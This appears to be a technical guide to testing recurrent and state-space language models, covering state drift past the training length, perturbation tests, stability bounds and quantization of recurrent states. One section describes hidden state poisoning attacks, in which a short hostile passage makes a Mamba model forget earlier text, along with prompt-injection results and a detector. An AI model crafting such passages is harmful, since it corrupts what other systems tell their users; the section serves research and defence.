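Tests on joined documents show whether old text does harm, but not whether the model can use it, since the documents have little to do with each other. Long books avoid this problem, but their later text can be easier to predict. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) measured loss over 128,000 tokens of text from books and, as a control, cleared the context every 32,000 tokens. Loss still fell by 0.010 to 0.015 nats from the first segment to the fourth, so the later text was easier. A flat loss curve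 on such text may therefore hide a slight deterioration. Comparing the model with a reference model on the same text corrects for this. One recurrent design in the study, LaCT, lost its advantage over a transformer with a 4,000-token attention window near 85,000 tokens.

### Comparing states by layer and head

A rise in loss doesn't show that the state is responsible, so the tester also saves the states at several positions before and after the training length and compares their mean and standard deviation for each head over many texts. The state starts at zero and changes a great deal in the first few hundred tokens of any run, so the right baseline is the last part of the training range. Comparing two separate sets of texts at the same position shows how much of the variation comes from sampling. Running the updates in 32-bit precision keeps rounding from causing drift of its own.

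Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that in the official Mamba-2 with 130 million parameters, the standard deviation of the whole state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at 2,048, the training length. A few heads caused the increase, while most behaved normally. A single figure for the whole state can hide large growth in a few heads. If 2 heads in 100 grow tenfold and the other 98 don't change, the overall standard deviation rises only from 1 to 1.73.

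Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 an input of only line breaks. The mean and variance of some heads changed sharply once the input passed the training length, and in one of these heads a few outlying channels accounted for most of the increase.

At extreme lengths the growth can become unbounded. In *SANE*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a 400-million-parameter RWKV-7 model, with a training length of 4,096 tokens, on a stream of up to 100 million tokens. Within the training length, most entries of the state were below 0.1 and a few reached 10 to 20. At 528,000 tokens, large values began to spread in a few heads. By 10 million, some exceeded 100, although most entries were still small. Near 20 million tokens, the state's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) passed $10^{19}$ and the calculation overflowed.

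### The unexplored states hypothesis

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu explain the failures with what they call the unexplored states hypothesis. A model's output at any position depends on the current token and the state. Tokens have much the same distribution at position 50,000 as at position 500, so if performance collapses, the likely reason is a change in the states. Training on sequences of length $T$ that start from a zero state exposes a model only to the states that occur in the first $T$ positions. With enough training, the model overfits to those states and performs badly on others.

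It fits what they found when they trained models from scratch. Models trained on short texts failed on longer ones. Training on longer texts helped, and larger models needed longer training texts. More training also made models worse at handling inputs beyond the training length. A Mamba-2 with 85 million parameters and a training length of 1,024 tokens began to fail on longer inputs only after training on about 13 billion tokens, more than 7.5 times the amount usually considered optimal for its size. A tester who examines an early checkpoint may therefore miss a failure that the finished model has.

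Factors other than the training length also matter. In a smaller model, extending the learning-rate warmup from the first 10% of training to the first 25% worsened performance on long inputs. Kamber and Parhi argue that the training length alone cannot determine how a model behaves on longer sequences. They studied a simple linear network whose prediction is a weighted sum of past inputs, with one set of weights for each distance into the past. Training on sequences of 16 steps determines the weights for distances up to 16 and leaves the others free, so two networks can make identical predictions for the first 16 steps and completely different ones after that.

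The network that training produced depended on the learning rate. The networks were trained on 4, 8 or 16 steps and tested on 10,000. At rates of 0.016 and 0.017, the error stayed close to the best possible. When the rate was high enough to make the training loss jump up and down, every run failed on longer sequences. The network has no gates and only one layer, so we can't infer anything about Mamba from these rates. But the argument still limits the hypothesis, because whether a state that never occurred in training causes trouble depends on the solution that training found.

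### Training from different initial states

If unfamiliar states are the problem, practice with them should solve it, even on short texts. A recurrent layer makes this easy, since a non-zero initial state $h_{-1}$ only adds one term:

$$h_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t} A_{s+1:t}B_s x_s \;+\; A_{0:t}\,h_{-1}$$

The sum is what the current text wrote, and $A_{0:t}$ is the product of the keep factors (or matrices) up to $t$. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained the official Mamba-2 models for 100 further steps, about 0.02% of their original training, with four kinds of initial state:

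| Initial state in the extra training | 370M | 780M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise with one fixed variance | Slightly better | No repair | No repair |
| Random noise with each head's own mean and variance | Much better | Much better | No repair |
| Final state of an unrelated text (state passing) | Works to 32K | Works to 32K | Works to 32K |
| Final state of the preceding chunk of the same text | Works to 32K | Works to 32K | Works to 32K |

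The last method is known as truncated backpropagation through time, because the training signal does not flow back from one chunk to the one before. State passing did about as well, so training requires realistic states but not long texts presented in order. The fitted noise failed on the largest model even though it had the right mean and variance in every head. It lacked the dependencies between entries that real states have, and a drift test that compares only means and variances can miss such a difference.

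State passing uses the final states from the previous batch as starting states, but resets the state to zero one time in ten so that the model still works without earlier context. A state can carry traces of many texts, because the previous text may itself have started from a passed state. At this reset rate, the average chain is ten texts, or about 20,000 tokens. The model therefore trains on states from long histories even though each text has only 2,048 tokens.

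After 500 training steps with state passing, about 0.1% of the original training, the models worked on sequences of 128,000 tokens. Mamba-1 needed 1,000 steps. The method also fixed a gated linear attention model trained on sequences of 512 tokens and a small RWKV-6 model trained on sequences of 256.

A model that used only the last 2,048 tokens could still have low perplexity at 128,000 tokens, so the researchers also tested tasks that need older text. State passing improved a 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 on BABILong, which tests reasoning over facts scattered through long documents, at lengths up to 256,000 tokens. A model of the same size, fine-tuned with fitted noise on 2,048-token passkey examples, found the passkey every time in 256,000-token sequences. In small models trained to copy strings of 50 to 100 tokens, state passing modestly improved accuracy at length 300, from 27% to 47%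 of characters.

### Effective Remembrance

The loss curve shows that a model gets worse, but not whether old text is to blame. For this Buitrago Ruiz and Gu introduced Effective Remembrance, the distance between the model's prediction from the full context and its prediction when the first $t$ tokens are missing:

$$\mathrm{EffRem}_T(t) = d\big(q(\cdot \mid x_{0:T}),\; q(\cdot \mid x_{t:T})\big)$$

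Here $q$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token. For $d$ they use total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a vocabulary has three words. With the full context the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and with only the recent part 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The total variation is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3$$

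In ordinary text, the value should be near zero when $t$ is small compared with $T$. The first page of a long document rarely changes which word comes next on the fortieth, so removing it should barely alter the prediction. But at position 8,192, four times its training length, the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 made predictions that still depended strongly on the first tokens. After state passing, that dependence was much weaker.

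In a passkey task, a high value is desirable if the tester removes the part of the text that contains the passkey. Effective Remembrance measures only the size of the old text's influence, but the tester can use the actual next word to check whether that influence helps. In the three-word example, the full context lowers the loss by 0.56 nats if the first word comes next, since $\ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.56$, and raises it by 0.69 nats if the second word comes next. Effective Remembrance is 0.3 in both cases, so a tester should also report the average difference in loss between the full and the shortened context.

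### Why the size of the state is weak evidence

Growth in the norm of the state is not a reliable sign of failure. After state passing, the repaired 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 worked on long inputs, even though its state norm was larger than the original model's at almost all positions and some heads had a larger standard deviation. Its states were more stable and no longer changed much after the training length. A limit on the norm set just above the original model's normal range would have triggered a false alarm for the repaired model.

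A model can fail even when its state stays small. Lin and colleagues added a soft limit to RWKV-7 that compresses extreme state values after every 16 tokens, and fine-tuned versions with ten different settings. All of them stayed finite over 100 million tokens. With a fairly tight limit (a setting of 5), average accuracy on 11 mathematics benchmarks fell from 43.5% without a long prefix to 33.5% after a prefix of 100 million tokens. With a looser limit (8), it fell from 44.1% to 0.15%, even though the state didn't overflow and perplexity stayed bounded.

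State entries can become extremely large even within the training length, while the loss looks normal. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *KDA+*, trained Gated DeltaNet-2 models on sequences of 64,000 tokens, and three of eight pretraining runs broke down. In one run that finished, a state entry had reached $3.2 \times 10^{36}$, about a hundredth of the largest number the 32-bit format can hold.

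They traced the growth in a failed run to the update rule. Gated DeltaNet-2 reads the content to erase along one direction and subtracts it along another, which can enlarge the state instead of shrinking it. When they replayed the text that had triggered the failure and blocked all writes after token 64, the state kept growing, while the states of Gated DeltaNet and KDA shrank. Crowding did not cause this growth, since nothing new was entering the memory.

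The norm is worth recording because it takes little compute and can give early warning of overflow. To show harm, the tester also needs a rise in loss or a drop in task accuracy at the same positions, and ideally an intervention on the affected heads that reverses that change.

### Drift or over-retention?

The over-retention account and the unexplored states hypothesis are closely related. In the first, the model fails because it doesn't forget old content, and in the second, because it never learned to use some states. In the one-number memory, for example, the keep factor of 0.9999 causes both high retention and drift. Chen and colleagues themselves say that the sudden failure must come from a change in the state's distribution, and they compare it to overfitting on short contexts.

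Much of the evidence, including the gains from forced forgetting, fits either account. State passing gives the model practice with unfamiliar states, but it also rewards the model for discarding what an unrelated text left behind, and noise has the same two effects. Two results favour drift more clearly. The model fine-tuned with fitted noise could retrieve a passkey from 256,000 tokens, so the repair did not depend on forgetting everything old. The tighter limit on RWKV-7 left the many small entries nearly unchanged, so whatever old content they held was still there when the model solved problems. Neither result is decisive, because the first model may have kept the passkey and dropped the filler, and the extreme entries in RWKV-7 may also have held old content.

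More direct experiments are possible:

- **Measure retention after the repair.** The tester computes the first token's retention from the gates before and after state passing. If the repaired model works while retaining as much as before, retention was not the cause.
- **Vary content and length separately.** One input packs many different facts into the training length, and another repeats the same few sentences far beyond it. Over-retention predicts more damage from the first input and drift predicts more from the second, provided the saved states confirm that only the second has left the training range.
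- **Rescale the drifting heads.** Multiplying a head's state by a constant can restore its usual standard deviation without changing the proportions of old and new content. If predictions recover, the size of the values was doing the harm. In layers that normalise each head's output, the rescaling may cancel out, so a null result there means little.

### Hybrid models

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu left hybrids to future work. Later experiments mostly test accuracy on short artificial sequences, and their results are mixed. In *Retrievit* (2026), hybrids trained to retrieve short token patterns from sequences of up to 100 tokens generalized almost perfectly to longer ones, better than Mamba-2 or a transformer alone. In *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026), hybrids also outperformed both pure designs after training on lengths of 20 to 50.

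Attention can also interfere with what the recurrent layers learn. In *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids*, Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) trained hybrids on a task that combines state tracking with recall, and the attention layers learned shortcuts that worked only at the training lengths. When the team started training the attention layers later, accuracy stayed above 90% on sequences three times as long as those used in training. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) similarly reports that hybrids trained with shorter attention windows were better at retrieving information from longer texts.

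Performance on longer sequences also depends on how attention connects to the recurrent layer. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) compared attention over a recurrent layer's states with attention over its proposed updates. In the lower layer, attending to updates harmed performance on longer sequences much less, but in the upper layer, attending to states gave better and more consistent results. One hybrid's success is therefore weak evidence that a different layout will work, or even that the same layout will work when trained from another random start.

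Adding a few attention layers doesn't keep the recurrent state stable either. In the Gated DeltaNet-2 experiments, two of four hybrid pretraining runs failed, compared with one of four purely recurrent runs. Four runs of each kind are too few to show that hybrids are worse.

A rising loss curve is harder to interpret in a hybrid model because attention can also cause the rise. In *Universal Test-Time Training*, full-attention models deteriorated sharply beyond their training length. To isolate the recurrent layers, a tester can restrict attention to a recent window no longer than the training length throughout the run and let the recurrent state build up as usual. If loss still rises with position, and rises more than in a control run with the same attention window but with the recurrent state cleared at intervals, the recurrent state is the likely cause.

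*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that apply the same block repeatedly to the whole input. This recurrence runs over layers, not tokens, so the paper's results on longer sequences are not evidence about drift in a recurrent state.

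## Measuring the response to a changed input or state

A tester can measure the effect of changing one word of the input, or one number in the state, by running the model with and without the change. Auditors often need to know this effect, and a drift test doesn't show it because it compares states across many texts. If a typing error on page 2 still affects an unrelated answer on page 40, the memory is fragile. If correcting a date on page 2 doesn't change the answer to a question about that date, the memory has lost it.

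### The paired-run test

1. Let the model read a text up to a chosen token. Save the recurrent states of all layers, the convolution buffers and, in a hybrid, the KV cache.
2. Load the saved data into two copies of the model. Leave one copy alone as the reference. In the other, replace the next token or add a small change to the state of one head.
3. Feed both copies the same later tokens, taken from a real text.
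4. At every token, record the gap in the state and the gap in the output.

A useful measure of the change in state is the size of the difference between the changed and reference states divided by the size of the reference state, calculated separately for each head. For the output, a useful measure is the KL divergence from the reference run's next-token probabilities to those of the changed run.

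Changing one head's state tests the recurrent memory better than changing a token does. A changed token affects every layer, stays in the convolution buffers for a few tokens and, in a hybrid model, permanently changes an entry in the KV cache. A change to one head's state starts in that head alone, with identical caches.

The test needs a control run in which nothing changes. Any gap between its results and the original run's comes from rounding or from software that doesn't repeat its calculations exactly, and the tester can't count a gap below that level as a response. The tester should also try changes of several sizes and use the range in which doubling the change doubles the gap. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added random changes of different sizes to the input vectors of a small transformer. In the middle layers, the gap was proportional to the change, except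 when the change was so small that 16-bit rounding set a floor.

### How a gap passes through the gated delta rule

Call the reference state $S_t$, the changed state $S'_t$ and the gap $E_t = S'_t - S_t$. Suppose that after the change both runs have the same gates, write strengths, keys and values. Both then add the same write at each token, and it cancels when we subtract one update from the other:

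$$E_t = \alpha_t\, E_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$$

Later text adds no term to the gap, and it can't enlarge the gap if keys have length 1 and $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 2.

When no later key overlaps with the gap, only the keep factor shrinks it. At a keep factor of 0.99, the gap after $n$ steps is $0.99^n$ of its original size, and it halves after

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.99} \approx 69 \text{ steps}$$

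The gap shrinks faster when later keys overlap with it. If the gap lies along one direction and a later key has an inner product $c$ with that direction, the erasing term multiplies the gap's size by $\sqrt{1-\beta(2-\beta)c^2}$. With $\beta = 1$, a key in the same direction removes the gap completely, and a key with $c = 0.6$ leaves 80% of it. For random 128-dimensional keys, $c^2$ averages 1/128, so at the same $\beta$ the gap halves after about 50 steps instead of 69. With $\beta = 2$, which Olmo Hybrid's layers can approach, the erasing term reverses the part of the gap that lies along the key but doesn't change the gap's size.

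The layer's output differs by $E_t q_t$, so the gap $E_t$ affects the output only when a query overlaps with it. A large gap can have no visible effect for thousands of tokens and then change an answer. The shared text should therefore end with a question about the changed content. A single write also creates a gap, between a run that has it and a run that doesn't, so the same product describes how long that write can affect later words.

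If the model's first layer is recurrent, the formula is exact there for a changed state, apart from rounding, because that layer computes its gates and keys from the tokens alone and both runs use the same tokens. A mismatch in the first layer therefore points to an error in the test code. In higher layers, the size of the mismatch shows how much of the gap comes from changed gates, keys and values.

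### Lyapunov exponents and contraction

The usual summary of such a test is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a small gap grows or shrinks per step. Over $K$ steps it is

$$\Lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\,\ln\frac{\|E_K\|}{\|E_0\|}$$

A positive value means that nearby runs separate exponentially. A gap of size $\delta$ then reaches size one after about $\ln(1/\delta)/\Lambda_K$ steps, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026). With an exponent of 0.05, a gap of one millionth takes about 276 steps. The memory with a keep factor of 0.99 has an exponent of $\ln 0.99 \approx -0.01$. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the long-run value for the direction in which gaps grow fastest, and a positive one is a standard sign of chaos.

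An average can hide a lot, since a gap may grow a hundredfold before it fades. Contraction is a stricter property. It requires every small gap to shrink by at least a fixed fraction at every step. Zakwan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory*, give a definition that also covers systems with a controller. Without one, it comes down to

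$$J_t^\top M_{t+1} J_t \prec (1-\rho)\, M_t$$

where $J_t$ is the matrix that carries a small gap through step $t$, $\rho$ is a fixed rate between 0 and 1, and $M_t$ sets how much each direction counts when we measure the gap. The symbol $\prec$ means that the inequality holds for every direction. If all directions count equally, the squared size of the gap must fall by more than the fraction $\rho$ at every step. A constant keep factor of 0.99 satisfies this for any $\rho$ below 0.0199. Mamba doesn't satisfy it for any fixed $\rho$, because its step size can come arbitrarily close to zero, and its keep factor then comes arbitrarily close to 1.

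Gates that change from token to token cause a further difficulty. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, point out that a system can switch between matrices that are each stable and still have a state that grows without limit. Take

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

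Repeatedly applying either matrix alone makes every gap fade, but alternating them multiplies a gap by about 4.5 every two steps. Mamba's recurrence avoids this because it scales each entry separately, and the delta rule does because its erasing matrix is symmetric and never lengthens a vector. In Gated DeltaNet-2 the erasing matrix is no longer symmetric, which is how the state could grow with no new writes.

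### The 2024 stability proof

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) gave an early answer for Mamba in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*. They examined whether small rounding differences would compound during fine-tuning in 16-bit precision.

A difference in a state entry decays by the same factor as an old write, $\exp(A\sum_t \Delta_t)$, so its Lyapunov exponent is $A$ times the average step size. Since $A$ is never positive and the step size is never negative, the largest Lyapunov exponent can't be positive. Halloran and colleagues concluded that small changes within the layer do not make its states or outputs diverge exponentially.

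This is correct, but it covers less than the title suggests. The derivative covers only the recurrence of a single layer. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (Humphries and Midgley, 2026) notes that it also holds the step size, write vector and read vector at their original values. In a real run, a changed input alters all three.

The proof also allows an exponent of exactly zero, in which case gaps can persist or even grow. A memory with a keep factor of 1 has an exponent of zero and keeps every error forever. A gap that grows in proportion to the length of the text also has an exponent of zero, since $\ln K / K$ goes to zero as $K$ grows.

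### Why a stable layer does not make a stable model

In a full model, the output of each layer feeds the layers above. A gap in layer 1 changes the input to layer 2, and layer 2 then computes different gates, keys and values. With a one-number memory that has keep factor $a_t$ and write $w_t$, and primes for the changed run, the gap becomes

$$h'_t - h_t = a_t\,(h'_{t-1} - h_{t-1}) + (a'_t - a_t)\,h'_{t-1} + (w'_t - w_t)$$

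Only the first term fades, while the others create new differences between the runs at every token. For example, if both runs hold the value 10 and one applies a keep factor of 0.99 and the other 0.98, they differ by 0.1 after one step.

The rest of a Mamba block can also enlarge a gap, because it multiplies the recurrence's output by a second signal computed from the same input. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (Cevaal, de Jong and Lazar, 2026) shows that the product of two functions with limited sensitivity also has limited sensitivity if both functions stay within fixed bounds. Without those bounds it may not. For example, $x \times x$ turns a change of 0.1 in $x$ into a change of 0.21 near $x = 1$ and about 20 near $x = 100$. The paper outlines how to bound the sensitivity of a whole Mamba network for inputs within a limited range, and leaves a full stability analysis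 to later work.

In the transformer that Jaca and colleagues examined, both the attention and the feed-forward parts could amplify a small change at every layer, while normalisation counteracted this. The change grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level in the middle and shrank in the last ones. Hybrid models have the same kinds of parts between their recurrent layers, so a proof about the recurrence alone doesn't cover most of the steps between a changed state and a changed output word.

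During text generation, the gap between two runs can grow suddenly. Suppose the two most likely next tokens score 5.000 and 4.999. A gap that shifts one score by 0.002 can reverse their order, and the two runs then continue from different text. Jaca and colleagues observed this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which always chose the most likely token in their experiment. After a tiny change to the prompt's vectors, both runs at first produced the same tokens, and the gap between their internal vectors sometimes shrank, which gave a negative exponent. The gap then jumped when one token differed. About nine in ten pairs of runs followed this pattern.

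A smooth exponential curve fits such jumps badly, so Jaca and colleagues also report the first-divergence time, the number of tokens generated until the runs choose different tokens. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists the Lyapunov exponent of generation as not yet measured for language models. The DeepSeek model is a transformer, but a recurrent model chooses a token from a list of scores in the same way.

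A tester should run the test in two modes. Feeding both runs the same later tokens measures how the recurrent state handles a difference between them. Letting each run generate its own text measures how soon that difference changes a word. In the second mode, it helps to record how close the top two scores were at the first different word and whether the final answers agree, since two runs may differ by a synonym and still reach the same conclusion.

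### A bound that holds at every length

A paired run tests one change in one text, and another change may have a larger effect. A mathematical bound limits the effect of every change up to a given size, but earlier bounds for Mamba became useless on long texts. The bound by Cao and colleagues grows linearly with sequence length.

To see where the growth comes from, write the update of one state entry as a weighted average:

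$$h_t = g_t h_{t-1} + (1-g_t)\,c_t$$

The keep factor $g_t$ is $\exp(-\lambda\Delta_t)$, where $\lambda$ is the magnitude of the entry's fixed coefficient $A$. The equilibrium $c_t$ is the value the entry would settle at if the current input repeated forever. When the step size $\Delta_t$ is tiny, the entry keeps almost all of its previous value and takes in almost none of the new input.

The earlier bound measures the change in step size as a difference. Suppose $\lambda\Delta_t$ is 0.0001 in one run and 0.0101 in the other. The keep factors then differ by almost 0.01, about 99 times the weight of the new input in the first run. The bound has to allow for such an error at every token, and a keep factor so close to 1 removes almost none of the error from earlier tokens. The allowed errors therefore add up unless the step size has a lower limit well above zero. In one of the models that Humphries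 and Midgley trained, the lowest limit they could guarantee was about $10^{-21}$.

Humphries and Midgley measure the change as a ratio instead. They assume the step sizes of the two runs differ by at most a factor $e^\rho$ at every token. A tiny step size can then change only slightly, and the keep factor changes by at most $(e^\rho - 1)(1-g_t)$. So the new error at each step is at most a fixed fraction of the weight that the step gives to new input.

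Suppose also that the equilibria of the two runs never differ by more than $\eta$, that those of the changed run stay between $-M$ and $M$, and that both runs start from the same value in that range. The theorem then says that at every length

$$|h_t - h'_t| \le E, \qquad E = \eta + 2M(e^\rho - 1)$$

The proof shows that the new gap is at most $g_t$ times the old gap plus $(1-g_t)$ times $E$. This bound is a weighted average of the old gap and $E$, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. A gap that starts at zero therefore never exceeds $E$.

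With $M = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0$, the equilibria are the same in both runs, the step sizes differ by a factor of about 1.65, and the bound is $2(e^{0.5}-1) \approx 1.30$. Humphries and Midgley also constructed a bad case in which the equilibrium alternates between 1 and −1. One run takes the larger step whenever the equilibrium is 1, and the other takes it whenever the equilibrium is −1. The first state rises to about $0.65/2.65 \approx 0.245$ and the second falls to about −0.245, a gap of about 0.49. A numerical search found no larger gap than this kind of case produces. For small changes the bound is about twice the gap in the construction, so there is little room to improve it.

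The theorem covers a single state entry. It applies only when keep factors are between 0 and 1 and act on each entry separately, which rules out Mamba-3's complex-valued updates and the delta rule. Mamba's released code scales its writes slightly differently, and the version of the theorem for that code requires an upper limit on the step size. Accounting for rounding requires an extra term.

Humphries and Midgley bounded the response of whole blocks in two small two-block models, which they trained on one day of stock-market order data. Their bounds did not grow with sequence length. At 5,000 steps, the earlier kind of bound was about 540 times larger for one model and 20,000 times larger for the other. They then used the gradient to search for the most damaging small changes. The new bounds were still 306,000 to 3.2 million times as large as the effects this search found.

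Most of this slack arises because the calculation assumes the worst case at every stage of a block, though no single input produces them all together. When Humphries and Midgley instead computed a bound around one actual input, it was at most 13 times the attacks' result for small enough changes. This suggests that bounds for particular texts may become practical before bounds for all texts. Nobody has yet certified a released language model this way, and combining the blocks would be hard. In one of the small models, the normalisation step magnified a small change by at most 3.9 times on real inputs, but by about 653 times on a constant input. A guarantee for every input has to allow for the larger figure.

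### Fading errors and lasting memories

Not every gap should fade quickly, because the recurrence applies the same factors to errors and facts. At a keep factor of 0.99, both lose half their strength in 69 tokens, and at 0.9999 this takes about 6,900. The Mamba-2 heads that kept over 99.7% of the first token after 8,000 tokens would have kept the same share of an error introduced at that token. A layer that contracts at a fixed rate eventually loses everything it doesn't rewrite.

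Gates that vary from token to token reduce the conflict. The delta rule does too, because a new write under an old key also removes an error stored there. But neither mechanism can distinguish an error from a fact when both are stored under the same key.

The standard for judging a paired-run result should therefore depend on what changed. One good design tests two changes at the same place in a text. The first replaces a fact needed to answer a later question, such as a delivery date, and the second replaces a word with a synonym, such as "big" with "large". The difference in state caused by the new date should last until the question, and the model should answer with the new date. The difference caused by the synonym may also last, but it should have almost no effect on the answer. If both changes lose their effect, the memory is too short, and if both alter the answer, the model is reacting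 to noise.

### Hostile passages that overwrite the state

An attacker can exploit a model's tendency to forget earlier text. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tested whether a short passage could make a model lose what it had read before. The paper's benchmark, RoBench-25, uses the abstracts of 120 machine-learning papers, each with two true-or-false questions. The model reads one target abstract, then the hostile passage, then six other abstracts, and finally answers the questions about the target. A score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and 1 means it answered every question correctly.

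| Model | Design | Score without a passage | Range over seven passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 2.8B | Recurrent | 0.242 | 0.017 to 0.200 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.004 to 0.138 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Transformer, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.983 to 1.000 |
| Jamba 1.7 Mini | Mamba hybrid | 1.000 | 0.992 to 1.000 |
| Mamba-2 | Recurrent | 0.117 | 0.058 to 0.267 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 hybrid | 0.892 | 0.683 to 1.000 |

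In the last two rows, the prompt also reminded the model to focus on the target abstract. Mamba's score fell by 62% on average, and the drop was statistically significant for five of the seven passages. Mamba-2's results with these seven were mixed, but other passages reduced its score to 0.

The comparison with transformers does not clearly isolate the effect of architecture. Pythia had the same size and training data as Mamba, but it performed close to chance from the start, so its performance could not fall much. SmolLM3 started well above chance and its performance barely fell, but it had been instruction-tuned and Mamba had not. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no open instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size, so they base their claim that the weakness is architectural on how the recurrence works.

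None of the seven passages affected Jamba, whose attention layers still have access to the abstract. One passage from an automated search did reduce it to guessing, but that passage also reduced Pythia to guessing, though not SmolLM3 or two instruction-tuned Llama models, so the failure doesn't depend on a recurrent state. Prompt injection, in which a document contains new instructions for the model, gives better evidence that the hybrid is vulnerable. A hostile prefix raised the attack's success score from 0.49 to 0.74 on Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Models can also react to the prefix's content, so the effect may not come entirely from the state.

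A low score shows that the model couldn't answer, but not that its state had lost the abstract. To check whether it had, the tester can give two copies of the model different target abstracts, followed by the same text, and measure how much of the difference between their states remains. The tester does this once with the hostile passage and once with ordinary text of the same length, then compares the results.

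The attacks left a measurable sign in Mamba's block outputs. Le Mercier and colleagues recorded the size of each block's output at the token right after the passage. In blocks 28 to 37, larger outputs went with lower scores, with correlations stronger than −0.91 in every block and −0.97 in block 29. These figures come from one model and a small set of passages, so output size in the same blocks may not predict lower scores elsewhere.

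A follow-up, *CLASP* (2026), trained a detector on Mamba's block outputs. Le Mercier and colleagues report that it scored 99.3% on documents from a résumé-screening task, measured by F1, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. The score fell to 91.6% on kinds of passages absent from the detector's training data.

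## Testing for rounding error that builds up in the state

Rounding also disturbs the state, at every generated token if the software stores the state in fewer bits than it uses for calculation. Companies store numbers in fewer bits, which is called quantization, to save memory. Serving software commonly uses 32 bits for each number in the state, and Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *DAMP* that 256 simultaneous requests to Qwen3.6-35B need 80 GB for their recurrent states, including copies saved for reuse.

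A common 4-bit scheme stores each number as an integer from −7 to 7, with one scale shared by a group of numbers. The scale is the group's largest absolute value divided by 7. If the largest absolute value is 7, the stored values are spaced 1 apart, and an entry of 0.4 rounds to 0. With 8 bits, the integers run from −127 to 127, so the spacing shrinks to 0.055 and the same entry rounds to 0.386.

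### Why the state needs more bits than a KV cache

Software rounds a KV cache entry once, when storing it, and only reads it after that. With a recurrent state, the software rounds the result of each update, and the next update starts from that rounded state. Each new rounding error therefore adds to what remains of the earlier ones, which decay the same way as the gap between two paired runs.

For a one-number memory with a keep factor of 0.999, the total error after token $t$ is

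$$E_t = 0.999\,E_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the new rounding error. If every new error has the same size and sign, the total approaches $1/(1-0.999) = 1{,}000$ times a single error. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and the total settles at a typical size of $1/\sqrt{1-0.999^2} \approx 22$ times a single error.

If the rounding errors all have the same sign, their total is 226 times a single error after 256 tokens and takes about 3,000 tokens to reach 95% of its final size. A test on 256 tokens would therefore miss more than three quarters of the final error.

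Errors of constant sign arise when updates are smaller than the rounding step. If the grid has steps of 1, the memory starts at zero and every token adds 0.3, the exact state climbs towards 300, but the stored state stays at 0 because 0.3 rounds to 0 every time. Rounding can also cancel fading. On a fixed grid, a stored value of 100 becomes 99.9 after one token and rounds back to 100, so it never fades.

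Stochastic rounding avoids this bias by rounding 0.3 to 1 with a probability of 30% and to 0 otherwise. The average is then correct, but the typical error of a single step is about 1.4 times as large as with rounding to the nearest value.

In *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, Shin (2026) tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers. Storing the KV cache in 4 bits raised the loss by 0.028 nats, compared with 1.049 nats for the recurrent state. When loss rises by one nat, the probability the model assigns to the right token falls to 37% of its earlier value, on a geometric average.

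### The loop between the scale and the state

*When Dynamic Scaling Fails* (Jiang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this error grows. Jiang tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, Qwen3.5-2B and a purely recurrent Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion parameters, rounding the state after every token and leaving the rest of each model unchanged. The main variable was the decode horizon, which here means the number of tokens for which the state had been stored in rounded form.

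In tests that rounded the state with a new scale at every token, Qwen3.5-0.8B found a planted fact in all 12 trials when no step had been rounded. At 4 bits, it found the fact in one trial after 1,024 rounded steps and in none after 2,048. At 5 bits, it still found the fact in eight trials after 2,048 steps, and at 8 bits it succeeded in every trial up to 8,192 steps. At 4 bits, Mamba-2 could still find the fact after more rounded steps than Qwen3.5-0.8B could. But at 8 bits, Mamba-2 succeeded in only 8% of trials after 4,096 steps, compared with 75% without rounding.

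Jiang then measured how much worse each model predicted the next 256 tokens of a Wikipedia article after 2,048 rounded steps. The table gives the extra loss in nats, and its last row is a control that sets the recurrent state to zero at every token.

| State storage | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-2B | Mamba-2 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, new scale at every token | 5.39 | 6.21 | 7.22 |
| 4-bit, fixed scale | 4.82 | 4.08 | 2.55 |
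| 4-bit, fixed scale for every 32 channels | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.70 |
| State set to zero at every token | 3.05 | 4.08 | 3.19 |

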